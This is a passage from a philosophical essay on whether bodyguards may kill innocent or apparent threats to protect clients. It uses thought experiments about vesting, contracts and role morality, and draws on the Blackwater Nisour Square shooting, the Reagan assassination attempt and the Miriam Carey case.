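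Bazargan-Forward says that a contract prevails over an unenforceable duty to rescue. Other people may not use force to make the guard save the strangers, whereas the client can demand that he do what he agreed to do. This is open to question, since several countries, including France and Germany, punish people who fail to carry out easy rescues. But even if the contract prevails over the duty to rescue because that duty is unenforceable, the same reasoning gives it no priority over the duty not to kill, which is enforceable. Bystanders may use force to stop a killing, and the police must often do so.

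Lazar uses three cases about meteors to show that a permission not to save need not imply a permission to kill. In the first, two meteors are each about to hit a group of five people. A woman can divert both, but they will then crush two other people. Lazar assumes that she may divert them, since this kills two people but saves ten. In the second case, a third meteor is heading for her. She can either divert that one or save the ten, and no diverted meteor will harm anyone. Lazar assumes that she may save herself. In the last case, the only meteor is the one heading for her, and diverting it will kill two people.

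If she were allowed to give her own life the same weight in every case, she would be permitted to divert this last meteor. She may save herself rather than ten other people, and saving ten is more important than not killing two. Yet Lazar thinks it implausible that she may kill two people to save herself. So a guard deciding whether to kill cannot apply the fivefold weight from the drowning case unchanged.

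To explain the difference, Lazar separates a duty's gravity, or how much it weighs against other moral considerations, from its stringency, or how much it can require a person to give up. A requirement to die for the ten would make the woman a means of saving them, and he thinks treating people as resources is inherently objectionable. A requirement not to kill does not make her a means, because the two people would have been fine if she had never been there. Lazar therefore discounts what duties to rescue can require. Let M stand for this discount, P for all the other reasons behind a duty to rescue, and N for the reasons behind a duty not to kill. The duty to rescue is graver if P > N, but it is more stringent only if P × M > N. Lazar does not put a value on M. He finds it plausible that he need not give up his life unless this would save many thousands of people, but he suspects that this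 view may be selfish and that thirty or even twenty might be enough.

This explanation raises a problem for vesting even in the drowning case. A guard who saves the four strangers uses the lifebelt and his own arm, not his client, who goes without help. If people may save themselves only because morality should not turn them into resources, that gives the guard no reason to put her first. In the drowning case, the client can reasonably reply that she paid for the guard's services and that giving them to the strangers uses something of hers. That reply does not help in the well case, where the guard would spare the passer-by merely by not firing.

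Lazar offers another argument to people who think that someone may kill an innocent person to save their own life. A mother who would die to save her son regards living without him as at least as bad as dying. If she need not accept death to avoid killing somebody, Lazar argues, she need not accept the loss of her son either, so she may kill to save him. This argument seldom applies to a paid guard, who may be willing to die for a client because he takes the job seriously, without thinking that his life would be unbearable if the client died.

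McMahan, in a comment on Lazar's paper, objects that the meteor cases involve redirecting an existing danger, and that killing by creating a new one often seems worse. Philippa Foot compared the runaway trolley with a case in which doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill a sixth. Most people think it permissible to turn the trolley but not to release the gas. McMahan thinks it would likewise be wrong to destroy a meteor with a bomb that killed a bystander, even to save one's own child. The ray gun does not redirect anything, so Lazar's cases cannot justify the guard in using it. But McMahan's examples do not show that the guard would be wrong to use it, because the passer-by is the threat and the people killed in his examples are bystanders. As he notes, most of those who think a victim may kill a nonresponsible threat are reluctant to say that the victim may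 also kill bystanders in this way.

McMahan allows that a parent's reasons for saving a child may sometimes be stronger than the child's own. A parent might therefore be permitted to kill a bystander as a side effect of saving the child, even if the child could not permissibly do the same. If parents hire a guard for a small child, any special permission he has must come from them, because the child is too young to authorise him. On Lazar's view, the parents could authorise him to carry out their duty to protect the child. He might then be permitted to do more for the child than for an adult client who hired him directly.

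Others doubt that partiality can justify harming anyone who is not liable. Lazar names David Lefkowitz among the many philosophers who think duties to friends and family cannot override serious duties not to harm. Victor Tadros also doubts that the permission to favour oneself extends to harming others. If they are right, Bazargan-Forward's claim about the drowning swimmer might still be true, but it would not give a bodyguard permission to kill, because the client would have no such permission to vest in the bodyguard.

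A supporter of the agency answer can start from Quong's view that the client may kill the passer-by, and add only that the client may vest this permission in the bodyguard. The supporter then does not have to derive the permission to kill from the permission not to save. But it is not clear that the client's permission has the three elements that Bazargan-Forward finds in a right. The life is the client's, which supplies the status, and the conduct is firing. The demand is missing, because the client may try to kill the passer-by but has no claim that others let her succeed. She cannot demand that the passer-by accept being killed, because the passer-by has kept her right to life and may defend herself. Nor can the client obviously demand that other people stand aside. If a tourist held up a mirror that reflected the ray harmlessly into the sky, he would be protecting someone whom nobody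 has a right to kill, and it is hard to see how he would wrong the client.

People might still be able to vest a permission of this kind in an agent. Suppose the guard throws the ray gun down to the client, who fires it. Anyone who accepts Quong's view will think the client acts permissibly, and may hesitate to condemn the guard for throwing the gun. If the client cannot use their hands and orders the guard to fire, it can seem arbitrary that the guard may not pull the trigger. But people who think strangers may not kill the passer-by should also doubt that a stranger may throw the client a gun. The example therefore makes the agency answer attractive mainly to those who already think it permissible to help.

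The disagreement depends on why people may give their own lives extra weight. On one explanation, morality cannot reasonably require a person to accept death when she could prevent it. A rule against the guard's firing does not require this of the client, who has no gun and so no choice to make. The client dies, but the rule restricts only the guard, who loses nothing except perhaps his fee. On another explanation, people have a special claim to use their own efforts and resources to survive, and a guard who has agreed to help is among those resources. Vesting fits the second explanation much better, while Quong's account is compatible with either.

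### Two guards at the well

Suppose the passer-by also has a guard, who reaches the opposite side of the well with a pistol just as the client's guard raises the ray gun. Her guard can save her only by shooting the client's guard. On views like Quong's, she may shoot anyone who is about to vaporise her. If the client can vest a permission to kill in a guard, so can she, and both guards may shoot.

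This is no more contradictory than Alice and Ben each hiring a guide. But unlike Alice and Ben, neither guard was in danger until he chose to take part.

It also matters whether other people may intervene. In an example of Quong's, Frank has a lesser-evil justification for an act that will kill an innocent person as a side effect. Quong and Steinhoff both think the victim may fight back, a permission the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as controversial, but they disagree about whether Frank is liable to be harmed. Quong says he is not, because he acts with justification, does not mistakenly treat anyone as lacking rights, and is not culpable. Steinhoff replies that this assumes what Quong needs to prove, and that he, Adam Hosein and David Rodin all think justified attackers are liable.

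If Quong is right about Frank and vesting works, the client's guard is probably not liable either. The passer-by and her guard may then shoot him, but an uninvolved tourist may not. If Steinhoff is right and his view extends to guards, the client's guard is liable, and the tourist may shoot him too, since anyone can act on liability. The client's guard would still be permitted to fire, but that permission would not make it wrong for others to shoot him.

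The bodyguard cannot justify shooting the other guard as self-defence. His own life is in danger once the other guard aims at him, but he can remove that danger by lowering the ray gun. If he keeps aiming it and shoots the other guard as well, he does so to protect the client, and he again needs the client's permission to justify what he does.

If vesting doesn't extend to killing, the two guards are no longer in the same position. The client's guard is about to kill an innocent person without justification, which makes him responsible for a wrongful threat on Otsuka's definition. The passer-by's guard may shoot him without relying on any permission of hers, and so may the tourist.

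The contractualist argument is also much weaker at the well than at the jetty. When both sides in the water have proxies, more people may survive, because each proxy is another person who can help. At the well, one person will die if both guards hold their fire. If both may shoot, the guards may kill each other and the passer-by may still land on the client, leaving three people dead. People deciding in advance whether to allow proxies to kill innocent threats, including people who could afford a guard, would have good reason to reject a principle that permitted this.

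## Security contractors at Nisour Square

In the well case, everyone knows who is falling and who will die, but guards at work seldom know as much. On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a private company that the US State Department had hired to protect its diplomats in Iraq, opened fire at a Baghdad traffic circle called Nisour Square. They killed 14 civilians, none of whom was attacking anybody. Some of the guards said they had thought a white Kia was a car bomb. Vesting, in which a client shares a permission with the guard, does not obviously justify such killings, because no client may kill a harmless motorist. But a guard who has promised to protect someone still has to decide what to do when he cannot tell whether a motorist is harmless.

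### The white Kia

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Slatten* (2017), the main appeal ruling in the case, begins by describing a car bomb that exploded near a diplomat Blackwater was protecting. A back-up team called Raven 23 drove out in four armoured vehicles to support the evacuation. Its shift leader, Jimmy Watson, ignored his orders and took the team to Nisour Square to block traffic. The diplomat was with another team about a mile away, so a bomb in the Kia would have endangered the guards themselves and anyone else nearby.

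The driver of the Kia, Ahmed Al-Rubia'y, was a medical student taking his mother to an appointment, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, reported in *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder* (2019). The fullest account of how they died is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Slatten*, where the trial judge reviewed the evidence against Nicholas Slatten, the team's marksman. After traffic had stopped, Slatten, lying inside his vehicle with a sniper rifle, shot the student in the head through the windscreen. The student slumped over, and the car, still in gear, began to roll forwards at walking pace. Two Iraqi police officers ran to help and signalled to the convoy to stop shooting, but other guards fired machine guns and grenades at the car until it burned, killing his mother. They then shot people who were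 running away or taking cover, and at least one man who had his hands up.

The order of events matters because a car that keeps coming towards a convoy can look like a car bomb. Several witnesses accepted that guards could have seen the Kia as a threat once it was moving, but it was moving because one of the guards had killed the driver.

Paul Slough, the gunner on top of Slatten's vehicle, gave investigators a different account in the days after the shooting. He said that the driver of the Kia had headed straight for the convoy, ignoring shouts, hand signals and a water bottle he threw, and that he had shot the driver because he feared for his own life and his teammates'. The D.C. Circuit thought these statements trustworthy enough for a jury to hear, partly because Slough could be prosecuted for lying but not for what he admitted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later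 pointed out that he had contradicted himself and did not believe his estimate that the Kia was travelling at 40 miles an hour. It accepted that he might honestly, but mistakenly, have thought he fired first. Slatten told a colleague that he had shot an insurgent who was aiming at the convoy, but no other witness came close to supporting this.

Another guard, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty in 2008. The Department of Justice's *Factual Proffer in Support of Guilty Plea*, a statement of facts agreed between him and the prosecutors, describes the Kia as approaching the circle when the first shots hit it. The later trials produced much more evidence on this point, and most of it indicated that the car was stationary. Ridgeway admitted killing the student's mother by firing through the passenger's side of the windscreen, and agreed that this was unreasonable given what he could see.

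### What the guards had agreed to

Ridgeway and his teammates had each signed a promise to follow the US embassy's firearms policy. According to the Department of Justice, they understood that their mission was defensive and that they could not use suppressive fire or exercise police powers. They could use deadly force only against an imminent and grave danger, and only when there was no safe alternative. Under the policy, a guard's decision was to be judged from his point of view, allowing for the split second he might have to make it. The policy also listed ways to warn a driver, which included signalling and shouting, firing flares, pointing weapons and shooting into the engine block.

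The policy also listed signs of a car bomb, such as a car that sat low or lopsided, or a lone driver who stared at the motorcade or talked to himself. The Kia was moving slowly and had two people in it. A Blackwater analyst had warned a few days earlier that bombers might use a car of this type, but the warning applied to every white Kia in Baghdad, so it was weak evidence that any particular one carried a bomb.

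These rules complicate justifying the shooting by the guards' contract. The guards had promised to protect diplomats, but they had also promised to hold their fire in circumstances where an armed bystander, who had made no such promise, might have been free to shoot. Their agreement was therefore mostly a reason not to fire at Nisour Square.

The prosecutions took more than ten years. A judge dismissed the first case in 2009 because prosecutors had relied on statements that the State Department had compelled guards to make, but an appeals court revived it. In 2014 a jury convicted Slatten of murder and convicted Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and other offences. Slatten received a life sentence. Each of the others received 30 years and a day, almost all of it for using machine guns in a violent crime, an offence that carried a mandatory minimum.

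The D.C. Circuit overturned Slatten's conviction because the jury had not heard Slough's statements. It also struck down the other three men's 30-year sentences as cruel and unusual, because their jobs had required them to carry the weapons they used in a war zone and the court thought the deaths resulted more from "panic and poor judgment" than from any plan. But it upheld all but one of their manslaughter and attempted manslaughter convictions, because it still held them responsible for deciding to fire.

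Slatten's second trial ended without a verdict. At a third, in late 2018, jurors again convicted Slatten of murder, this time with Slough's statements in evidence, and he received another life sentence. The other three received new sentences of between twelve and a half and fifteen years, according to *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2019).

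President Donald Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2020) cited their military service and the appeal ruling that Slatten's jury should have heard more evidence. A later jury heard that evidence and convicted him, which the statement omitted. The statement also cited a recent disclosure that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. That might be a reason to doubt some of the physical evidence, but members of the convoy had also testified that they saw no reason for much of the shooting. The Department of Justice's *Presidential Pardons* describes the pardons as full, unconditional and not open to appeal. The pardons ended the men's punishment but did not settle whether the men had acted permissibly.

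### Threats that were only apparent

The student and his mother were apparent threats rather than innocent threats like the passer-by in the well, because they were not going to harm anyone. Killing them was therefore objectively wrong on all the views considered so far, including Thomson's and Quong's, which permit killing only when it saves someone. If insurgents had hidden a bomb in the Kia without the student's knowledge, he would have been an innocent threat, and the disagreement between Thomson, Quong and Otsuka would have applied to him.

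A guard who shoots an apparent threat can at most claim that he acted permissibly given his evidence. Slatten cannot claim even this if the jury was right to convict him of murder, because an honest belief that he had to defend himself would have been a defence. The men who fired at the rolling car have a better claim, but an honest belief is not enough to establish it, because someone who panics can sincerely believe what the evidence does not support.

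Suppose a more careful guard has good evidence that a driver is a bomber and shoots him, but the driver turns out to be harmless. Bazargan, who later proposed vesting, discusses a similar mistake in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (2014). A serial killer is at large in a small town, and his identical twin, whom nobody there knows about, knocks at a house to ask for directions. The resident shoots him, reasonably believing that he is the killer. Shooting him is wrong given the facts but not given her evidence. Bazargan regards her as blameless but still slightly responsible, because she could tell that shooting anyone, even an apparent murderer, is morally risky.

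He contrasts her with a woman who answers her phone without knowing that someone has rigged it to set off a bomb. This woman bears no responsibility, because answering a phone is not a risky kind of act. The careful guard is more like the resident. He knows he is firing a weapon at someone who may be harmless, and his employer trained him to look for that risk, so he cannot say it never occurred to him.

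This affects what other people may do to the guard. On a common view, which Bazargan calls the simple account, even slight responsibility makes the resident liable to be killed if that is the only way to save the twin. It is fairer for her to bear the harm, since only she took the risk. An Iraqi police officer standing beside the car would then have been permitted to shoot even a careful guard to save the driver. Bazargan thinks the simple account makes people who are barely responsible liable to too much. He proposes setting their liability by multiplying the harm they threaten by their degree of responsibility. A guard who was, say, 10 per cent responsible for a threatened death would be liable to only a tenth of that harm. Bazargan justifies the rest of the harm in killing him as a lesser evil than letting him kill the driver.

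Responsibility probably cannot be measured this precisely, but the police officer may intervene on either account. The guard's evidence can make it permissible for him to shoot without making it wrong for others to stop him. His contract does not change this, since neither the driver nor the officer agreed to it.

### Promising to kill

The basic objection to relying on a contract, according to an essay in the magazine Lacuna, is that promising to kill someone adds no moral weight to killing them. If it did, anyone who wanted to kill somebody could gain moral support for it by promising another person to do it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued more generally that if promising to do something wrong could make it right, people could escape any duty by promising to break it.

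Sidgwick's argument suggests that a promise to do wrong has no force against the right it would violate. This seems correct, and it applies equally to a guard's contract. If such promises had some force, which more important duties normally outweighed, then a sufficiently solemn promise, or enough promises to different people, could outweigh Sam's right to life.

Promises can still make a permissible act obligatory or wrong, but neither effect gives anyone permission to do something that would otherwise be wrong. A passer-by who sees a murderer approaching may perhaps leave the dangerous work of stopping him to someone else, but a guard who has agreed to do that work must do it. The embassy's rules made some permissible acts wrong by requiring guards to give warnings that the law of self-defence might not have required.

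The objection seems to make soldiers' oaths nearly irrelevant too. Even soldiers who fight for a just cause kill some innocent people. If an oath cannot justify an act that would be wrong without it, it cannot help to justify those killings. Lazar responds in *Authority, Oaths, Contracts, and Uncertainty in War*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that promises cannot make otherwise prohibited acts objectively permissible. But he argues that they can make such acts subjectively permissible, which he thinks matters because people who fight in wars rarely know all the relevant facts. He applies the argument to every kind of additional reason, so it should also cover a bodyguard's contract.

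A guard's promise could carry weight even when he does not know whether a driver is an attacker. He has promised to protect his client from attackers, not to kill innocent motorists, so the promise gives him a reason to stop the driver if the driver is a bomber, but no reason to shoot if the driver is harmless. If he cannot tell, he should give the promise some weight, in proportion to how likely it is to apply. This does not let him escape a duty by promising to break it, because the promise has force only if shooting the driver would break no duty.

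### A car that may carry a bomb

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. A car carrying only its driver is approaching a guard and his client, and the guard has no time to give a warning. If the car contains a bomb, the driver intends to set it off and will kill the client and three other people unless the guard shoots him. If there is no bomb, shooting the driver kills an innocent person and saves nobody. Suppose failing to save one person has a moral weight of 1, and killing an innocent person has a weight of 10.

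If p is how probable the guard thinks a bomb is on his evidence, the expected loss is 4p if he holds fire and 10(1 − p) if he shoots. Shooting is permissible if its expected loss is no higher than that of holding fire, which requires p to be at least 10/14, or about 71 per cent. At 70 per cent, the expected loss is 2.8 for holding fire and 3 for shooting, so the guard may not shoot.

Suppose that breaking his promise to protect the client makes holding fire worse by 0.5 if there is a bomb. The expected badness of holding fire is then 4.5 × 0.7, or 3.15, compared with 3 for shooting, so the guard may shoot. The contract changes the decision, as Lazar's argument implies it could, but it lowers the required probability of a bomb only from about 71 per cent to about 69 per cent. A stranger whose evidence made a bomb 71 per cent likely could also shoot, because anyone may stop a bomber.

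A supporter of contracts who gives the promise more weight risks counting the client's death twice. Protecting a client seems important in large part because the client will otherwise die, and the calculation already includes that death. The promise adds only the wrong of letting down someone who relied on it, and treating that wrong as half as bad as a death is already generous.

A driver could reasonably object to any lowering of the threshold for shooting. If guards shoot whenever they are 70 per cent confident, and their confidence matches the evidence, three in ten of the drivers they kill at that level of confidence will be harmless. A harmless driver can ask why a promise to somebody else should expose him to this risk. The guard can answer that holding fire exposes the client to a 70 per cent risk, and that the client has relied on him. This answer is respectable when the choice is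 already close, but it would be poor if the promise were the main reason for shooting, since the driver gained nothing from the contract.

When the evidence is weak, the contract cannot justify shooting. At a credence of 5 per cent, the expected loss from shooting is 9.5, while the expected loss from holding fire is 0.2 plus a twentieth of the promise's value. The promise would have to matter as much as 186 lives to justify shooting. On the facts Ridgeway accepted, his evidence was weak because the car was slow, had a passenger and showed none of the listed signs.

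Warnings usually matter far more than the promise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a guard initially thinks a driver is 50 per cent likely to be a bomber, and that every bomber ignores warnings but only one ordinary driver in ten does. If the driver stops, the guard can be confident that he is harmless. If he keeps coming, the guard should raise that probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent, which is well above the threshold even without the contract. This is a good reason for rules like the embassy's whenever there is time to follow them.

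Warnings provide this evidence only if the driver can respond. The Kia could keep rolling whether its driver was a dead student or a bomber, so a gunner who knew that his team had already shot the driver could learn very little from the car's failure to stop. A gunner who did not know this had a better excuse for finding it suspicious. That might reduce his blame for the first burst at the car, but not for shooting people who were running away from it.

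The guard may instead know that the driver is innocent. If he knows there is no bomb, p is zero and his promise has no weight. If he knows that there is a bomb and that the driver is unaware of it, the driver is an innocent threat. The guard may then have a lesser-evil justification for shooting if enough lives are at stake. If nothing permits him to shoot, he knows that shooting would be wrong, and Sidgwick's argument applies in full. The guard at the well is in this position, so Lazar's argument doesn't give him a permission that a stranger lacks.

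The guard might know exactly what will happen in the well and still be unsure whether Thomson is right that anybody may kill the passer-by. If he treated that doubt like doubt about a bomb, his contract could change his decision if he were already close to thinking that he may fire. Philosophers disagree about whether moral uncertainty can affect permissibility in this way. It is doubtful that it can, at least when someone's life is at stake, because a slave-owner who thought slavery might be permissible was still not permitted to own slaves. Treating moral doubt this way also would not help a guard who was confident that the client may fire and strangers may not. He would have to doubt whether the contract itself makes a difference, and he could not resolve that doubt by appealing to the contract.

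### Soldiers and private guards

Much of the public anger over Nisour Square was about the use of private guards in a war. Fabre's *In Defence of Mercenarism* (2010) argues that fighting for pay is not wrong in principle. People generally have a right to choose their occupation, and those who are entitled to defend themselves against unjust attack may need to buy help. Someone who joins a just war for money may have a poor motive, but that does not make a just killing unjust. Fabre's defence is qualified, and it does not cover a contractor who kills unjustly, since hiring someone to do something does not make it just.

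Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) that some things are valuable only when public officials do them. Their leading example is criminal punishment, which they think counts as the state's response to a crime only if the state carries it out itself. On their view, officials can act in the state's name because they take part in a practice of deferring to the public interest as the state conceives it, and politicians can guide that practice from within. Contractors do not take part in this practice, and however conscientiously they follow their instructions, they act on their own judgement of what the contract requires.

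Nisour Square is a useful test of this view because soldiers had been doing the same job. The D.C. Circuit heard evidence that army platoons had escorted diplomats in Baghdad until Blackwater took over most of the work. If soldiers had fired at the rolling Kia, they would have killed the same innocent woman on evidence that was no better. If the Kia had contained a bomb and a willing bomber, the private guards could have given the same justification as soldiers for stopping him. The value of stopping a murderer, unlike that of punishing a convict, doesn't depend on who does it.

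Dorfman and Harel's argument is more persuasive about the roadblock. Closing a busy public road and ordering strangers to stop exercises public power, and the guards understood that they had no police powers. Iraqi police officers helped them stop traffic, which may have given drivers some reason to obey. But a driver does not make himself liable to harm by ignoring armed men who have no authority to stop him. His refusal is at most evidence of what he intends, and he could have many innocent reasons for it, including fear of the armed men.

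A more practical objection to private guards is that they may be harder to hold to account. The law that allowed American courts to try the Nisour Square guards originally covered only contractors working for the Defense Department. In 2004, after abuses at the Abu Ghraib prison, Congress extended it to contractors of other agencies whose employment relates to supporting the Defense Department's mission. The guards argued that protecting diplomats did not qualify, but they lost, partly because their work had freed soldiers for other duties. Soldiers could not have raised this defence, because military courts can try them wherever they serve.

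This is a serious reason to regulate contractors, but better laws could remove it. Public employment does not guarantee accountability either. The White House statement that announced the four men's pardons also announced pardons for two former Border Patrol agents, Ignacio Ramos and Jose Compean, convicted over the shooting of a fleeing drug smuggler. An appeals court had upheld the use of the same firearms law against them that led to the Blackwater guards' 30-year sentences.

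## The Secret Service and the duty to take the bullet

The United States Secret Service guards presidents, vice presidents, their families and visiting heads of state. They are charges rather than clients, because the state assigns their guards. American law lets a president's relatives decline protection, but not the president. If an agent may put the president's life first, the permission probably comes from the agent's job rather than from an agreement with the president. The job also requires agents to be ready to take a bullet meant for someone else.

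### Hinckley and Carey

On 30 March 1981, President Ronald Reagan was walking to his limousine outside the Washington Hilton when John Hinckley fired six shots at him in less than two seconds. The Treasury Department, which then ran the Secret Service, gives a detailed account in its *Management Review on the Performance of the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (1981). Jerry Parr, the head of the president's detail, pushed Reagan into the car. Another agent, Tim McCarthy, turned towards the shots with his arms and legs spread, and a bullet hit him in the chest. Other bullets hit Reagan, a police officer and the press secretary, James Brady. Hinckley had chosen ammunition designed to explode on impact, and according to the Reagan Library's *March 30, 1981*, the bullet that hit Brady did explode.

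A bystander, Alfred Antenucci, jumped on Hinckley as he fired the last shot. An agent then dived on Hinckley, who was still pulling the trigger of the empty gun. Several other agents had drawn their weapons but held their fire because they saw people around him. Officers took Hinckley away alive.

In 1982 a jury found Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity. The National Law Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund's *An Assassin in the Crowd* records that he lived in a psychiatric hospital until 2016 and that his last court restrictions ended in June 2022. The verdict does not establish that he was a nonresponsible threat, because prosecutors at the time had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was sane, and jurors who were unsure had to acquit him. In 1984 Congress moved the burden of proof to the defendant, so a later jury might have convicted Hinckley on the same evidence about the same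 state of mind.

The legal test was also whether he lacked "substantial capacity" to appreciate that his act was wrong or to obey the law, and someone who lacks substantial capacity may still have some. CNN (2013) reported that less than two hours before the attack he wrote a letter saying that he might die in it. He therefore knew that his plan was dangerous, which is one of Otsuka's conditions for responsibility. It is much harder to say whether he was of sound mind and in control of himself, and the psychiatrists at his trial disagreed. Conversely, courts in the few American states that have abolished the traditional insanity defence may convict people who bear no moral responsibility for what they did.

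Miriam Carey, a 34-year-old dental hygienist, died on 3 October 2013 after a roughly seven-minute chase through Washington. According to *U.S. Attorney's Office Concludes Investigation Into The Death Of Miriam Carey* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia), she drove into a White House checkpoint without stopping. On her way out she hit a metal barrier and the off-duty Secret Service officer who had put it in her path. She then drove to the Capitol, where officers boxed her in at a traffic circle. She rammed a police car and drove along the pavement, forcing officers to run out of her way. Three of them fired eight shots, all of which probably missed.

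A minute later she came to raised barriers on the other side of the Capitol, hit another police vehicle and reversed towards a Capitol Police officer. He and a Secret Service officer fired nine shots each. Five bullets hit Carey, one fatally. She had no weapon. Officers then found her one-year-old daughter in the car, without serious injuries. WTVR's *No charges in motorist shooting near Capitol after wild chase* (2014) reports that the autopsy found the bullets had hit Carey from behind. This does not show that she was driving away, since the officer she reversed towards was behind her.

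In July 2014 the prosecutors announced that they would not charge anyone because they could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officers had used excessive force or acted with criminal intent. A federal civil rights charge would have required proof that an officer deliberately set out to do something the law forbids, and fear, negligence or bad judgement would not have been enough. The Washington Examiner's *No charges for officers in shooting near Capitol* described the decision as a finding that the force was not excessive, but the prosecutors made no such finding.

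Carey's relatives said she had postpartum depression, according to *Feds Find 'Insufficient Evidence' of Excessive Force in Capitol Death*, a copy of an NBC News report. Depression does not usually remove responsibility, though psychosis can. Carey died before anyone could examine her, so nobody can be sure whether she was an innocent aggressor.

The prosecutors described dangers to officers and other road users, but did not mention any danger to the president or anyone else under Secret Service protection. We can therefore learn little about partiality from her death, even though the Secret Service was involved. If the officers were justified in shooting her, it was because she endangered the man behind her car and other people nearby, and any police officer would have been justified in shooting her for the same reason.

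### One rule for every officer

The Secret Service is now part of the Department of Homeland Security. Just Security's *DHS, DOJ and Customs & Border Patrol Policies*, a collection of official rules, lists a February 2023 policy as the department's most recent. The policy allows deadly force only when necessary, meaning that the officer reasonably believes someone poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury to the officer or another person. Officers may not shoot at the driver of a moving vehicle unless they reasonably believe the driver poses such a threat, and they must first consider what the vehicle might do once it is out of control. Good Morning America reported that the policy also forbids force if a reasonably effective, safe and feasible alternative appears to exist.

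This test is the same for an agent standing beside the president as for a customs officer at an airport. Fault is not part of the test, so either may shoot a person in psychosis who is about to kill someone.

Earlier versions of the policy made one exception for protectors. Under DHS's *Department Policy on the Use of Force* (2018), most officers on land could not shoot at a vehicle's tyres or engine merely to disable it, but Secret Service personnel on protective duty could. The department classed this as less-lethal force because the person firing does not intend to injure anyone. DHS's *Use of Deadly Force Policy* (2004), which was in force when Carey died, had a similar exception.

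### The argument from the role

Someone who believes in role morality can accept all this and still argue that, morally, an agent may do more for a charge than a stranger may. On this view, protection lets officials appear in public and makes it harder to change a government by assassination, but it works only if guards are partial and put their charge first without hesitating. An agent who stopped to ask whether the president's life mattered more than other people's would be too slow, and nobody could rely on him. So if the practice of protection is justified, what a partial guard does for his charge is justified too, including killing an innocent threat.

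John Rawls gave a model for this reasoning in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), where he distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. A judge applies the law without asking whether sending this particular burglar to prison will do more good than harm. Legislators ask that question about having the law at all.

Unlike the argument from vesting, this argument does not depend on what the protected person wants. If a president shouted to his agents not to hurt an innocent person, their job would not change.

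The argument supports partiality better than it supports killing. A defence lawyer has to put her client first, and trials would go badly if she didn't, but she may not kill a witness. Guards need permission to kill innocent threats only if protection would be much worse without it, and it probably would not be. They protect people mostly by keeping weapons and strangers away from them. When an attack does come, agents seldom know that the attacker is innocent, so a ban on shooting people they know to be innocent would rarely affect them.

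Agents cannot diagnose a gunman in two seconds, and a rule requiring them to try would get presidents killed. A defender of the argument may raise this point, but it concerns subjective permissibility. An agent or an armed bystander with a clear shot at Hinckley while he was firing would have had every reason to take him for a guilty attacker, and neither would have needed a special permission to act on that evidence.

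### Applbaum's executioner

The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), objects to a common defence of what people do in their professional roles. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who executed criminals for Louis XVI, then Louis himself for the Revolution, and then the revolutionaries as one faction after another fell. Applbaum imagines Sanson arguing, as a professional, that he murders nobody because he only carries out sentences, and that an executioner who chose which sentences to carry out would not be doing his job.

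Applbaum replies that giving an act a new name within a practice does not stop the old description from being true. Striking out a batter is possible only under the rules of baseball, but people could cut off heads before there were any executioners. Sanson kills the person under the blade, whatever else he does on the scaffold, and that person's complaint is about being killed. Similarly, lawyers who persuade a jury of something they believe to be false may call this zealous advocacy, but they are still trying to deceive the jurors.

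The Treasury Department's reviewers used the vocabulary of protective work when they wrote that the agents at the Hilton had reacted as trained to "neutralize the assailant". A guard who neutralised the passer-by in the well would be killing her, and the choice of word would not lessen the harm to her.

The best reply to Applbaum admits that a prison officer, like a kidnapper, locks someone up, and that a prisoner may mind this as much as a hostage does. The officer may still do it, because a court has convicted the prisoner in a fair trial, under laws that protect the prisoner as well as everybody else. The officer's role matters because it is part of an arrangement that people can justify to the prisoner. Applbaum's point about descriptions does not rule this out, since the reply does not depend on giving the confinement a new name.

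A similar justification is hard to find for the passer-by, who has had no trial and has done nothing wrong. Perhaps the most promising one is that she benefits from living in a country where assassins rarely succeed, and that her risk of ever falling on a president was minute. People accept comparable risks from ambulances, which occasionally kill pedestrians on the way to save someone. But an ambulance driver who sees a pedestrian in the road must brake, even if the delay will kill the patient. We accept the risk from ambulances partly because their drivers try not to kill anyone, whereas the guard at the well would kill the passer-by on purpose.

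She also does not share equally in the benefits. Hardly anyone will ever have a Secret Service detail, unlike an ambulance, which anyone may need. The practice benefits an ordinary citizen by making government more stable. The reply to Applbaum therefore depends on how much a president's survival matters to everyone else.

### What a president's death costs other people

The Treasury Department's reviewers thought it mattered a great deal. They wrote that a democracy cannot allow violence to redirect or reverse the results of free elections. Their inquiry covered the officials responsible for financial markets as well as the president's bodyguards. If a president's death would start a war, and killing one innocent person was the only way to prevent it, many people would accept that the killing was justified as the lesser evil.

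But anyone can appeal to that justification, including a tourist at the rim of the well. It can even count against the person the guard protects. The Secret Service guards the spouses of former presidents. Suppose one of them is at the bottom of the well, and the person falling towards her is the serving president. Partiality favours firing the ray gun, because she is the guard's charge. If the president's death would be a disaster for millions of people, lesser-evil reasoning favours not firing. So anyone who thinks that a guard may fire only to save a serving president is relying on the value of the office rather than on the guard's role.

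The harm is also easy to overstate. When a president dies, the vice president takes over at once, usually with the same party and much the same policies. The concern about elections is mainly about violence. If assassins found that they could change policy by killing presidents, more of them might try, but nobody would learn this from a death caused by wind blowing someone into a well. A person in psychosis may not respond to such incentives either. The importance of the office is a good reason to spend a lot on protecting presidents, but a much weaker reason to kill innocent people who endanger them.

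### Taking the bullet

The job more clearly affects the risks that agents must accept. The Secret Service taught its agents to stay upright when someone fires near the president and to make themselves as large a target as possible. It also taught them to shield the president and get him away before trying to stop the attacker. A bystander at the Hilton who dropped to the ground did nothing wrong, but McCarthy would have failed in his duty if he had done the same.

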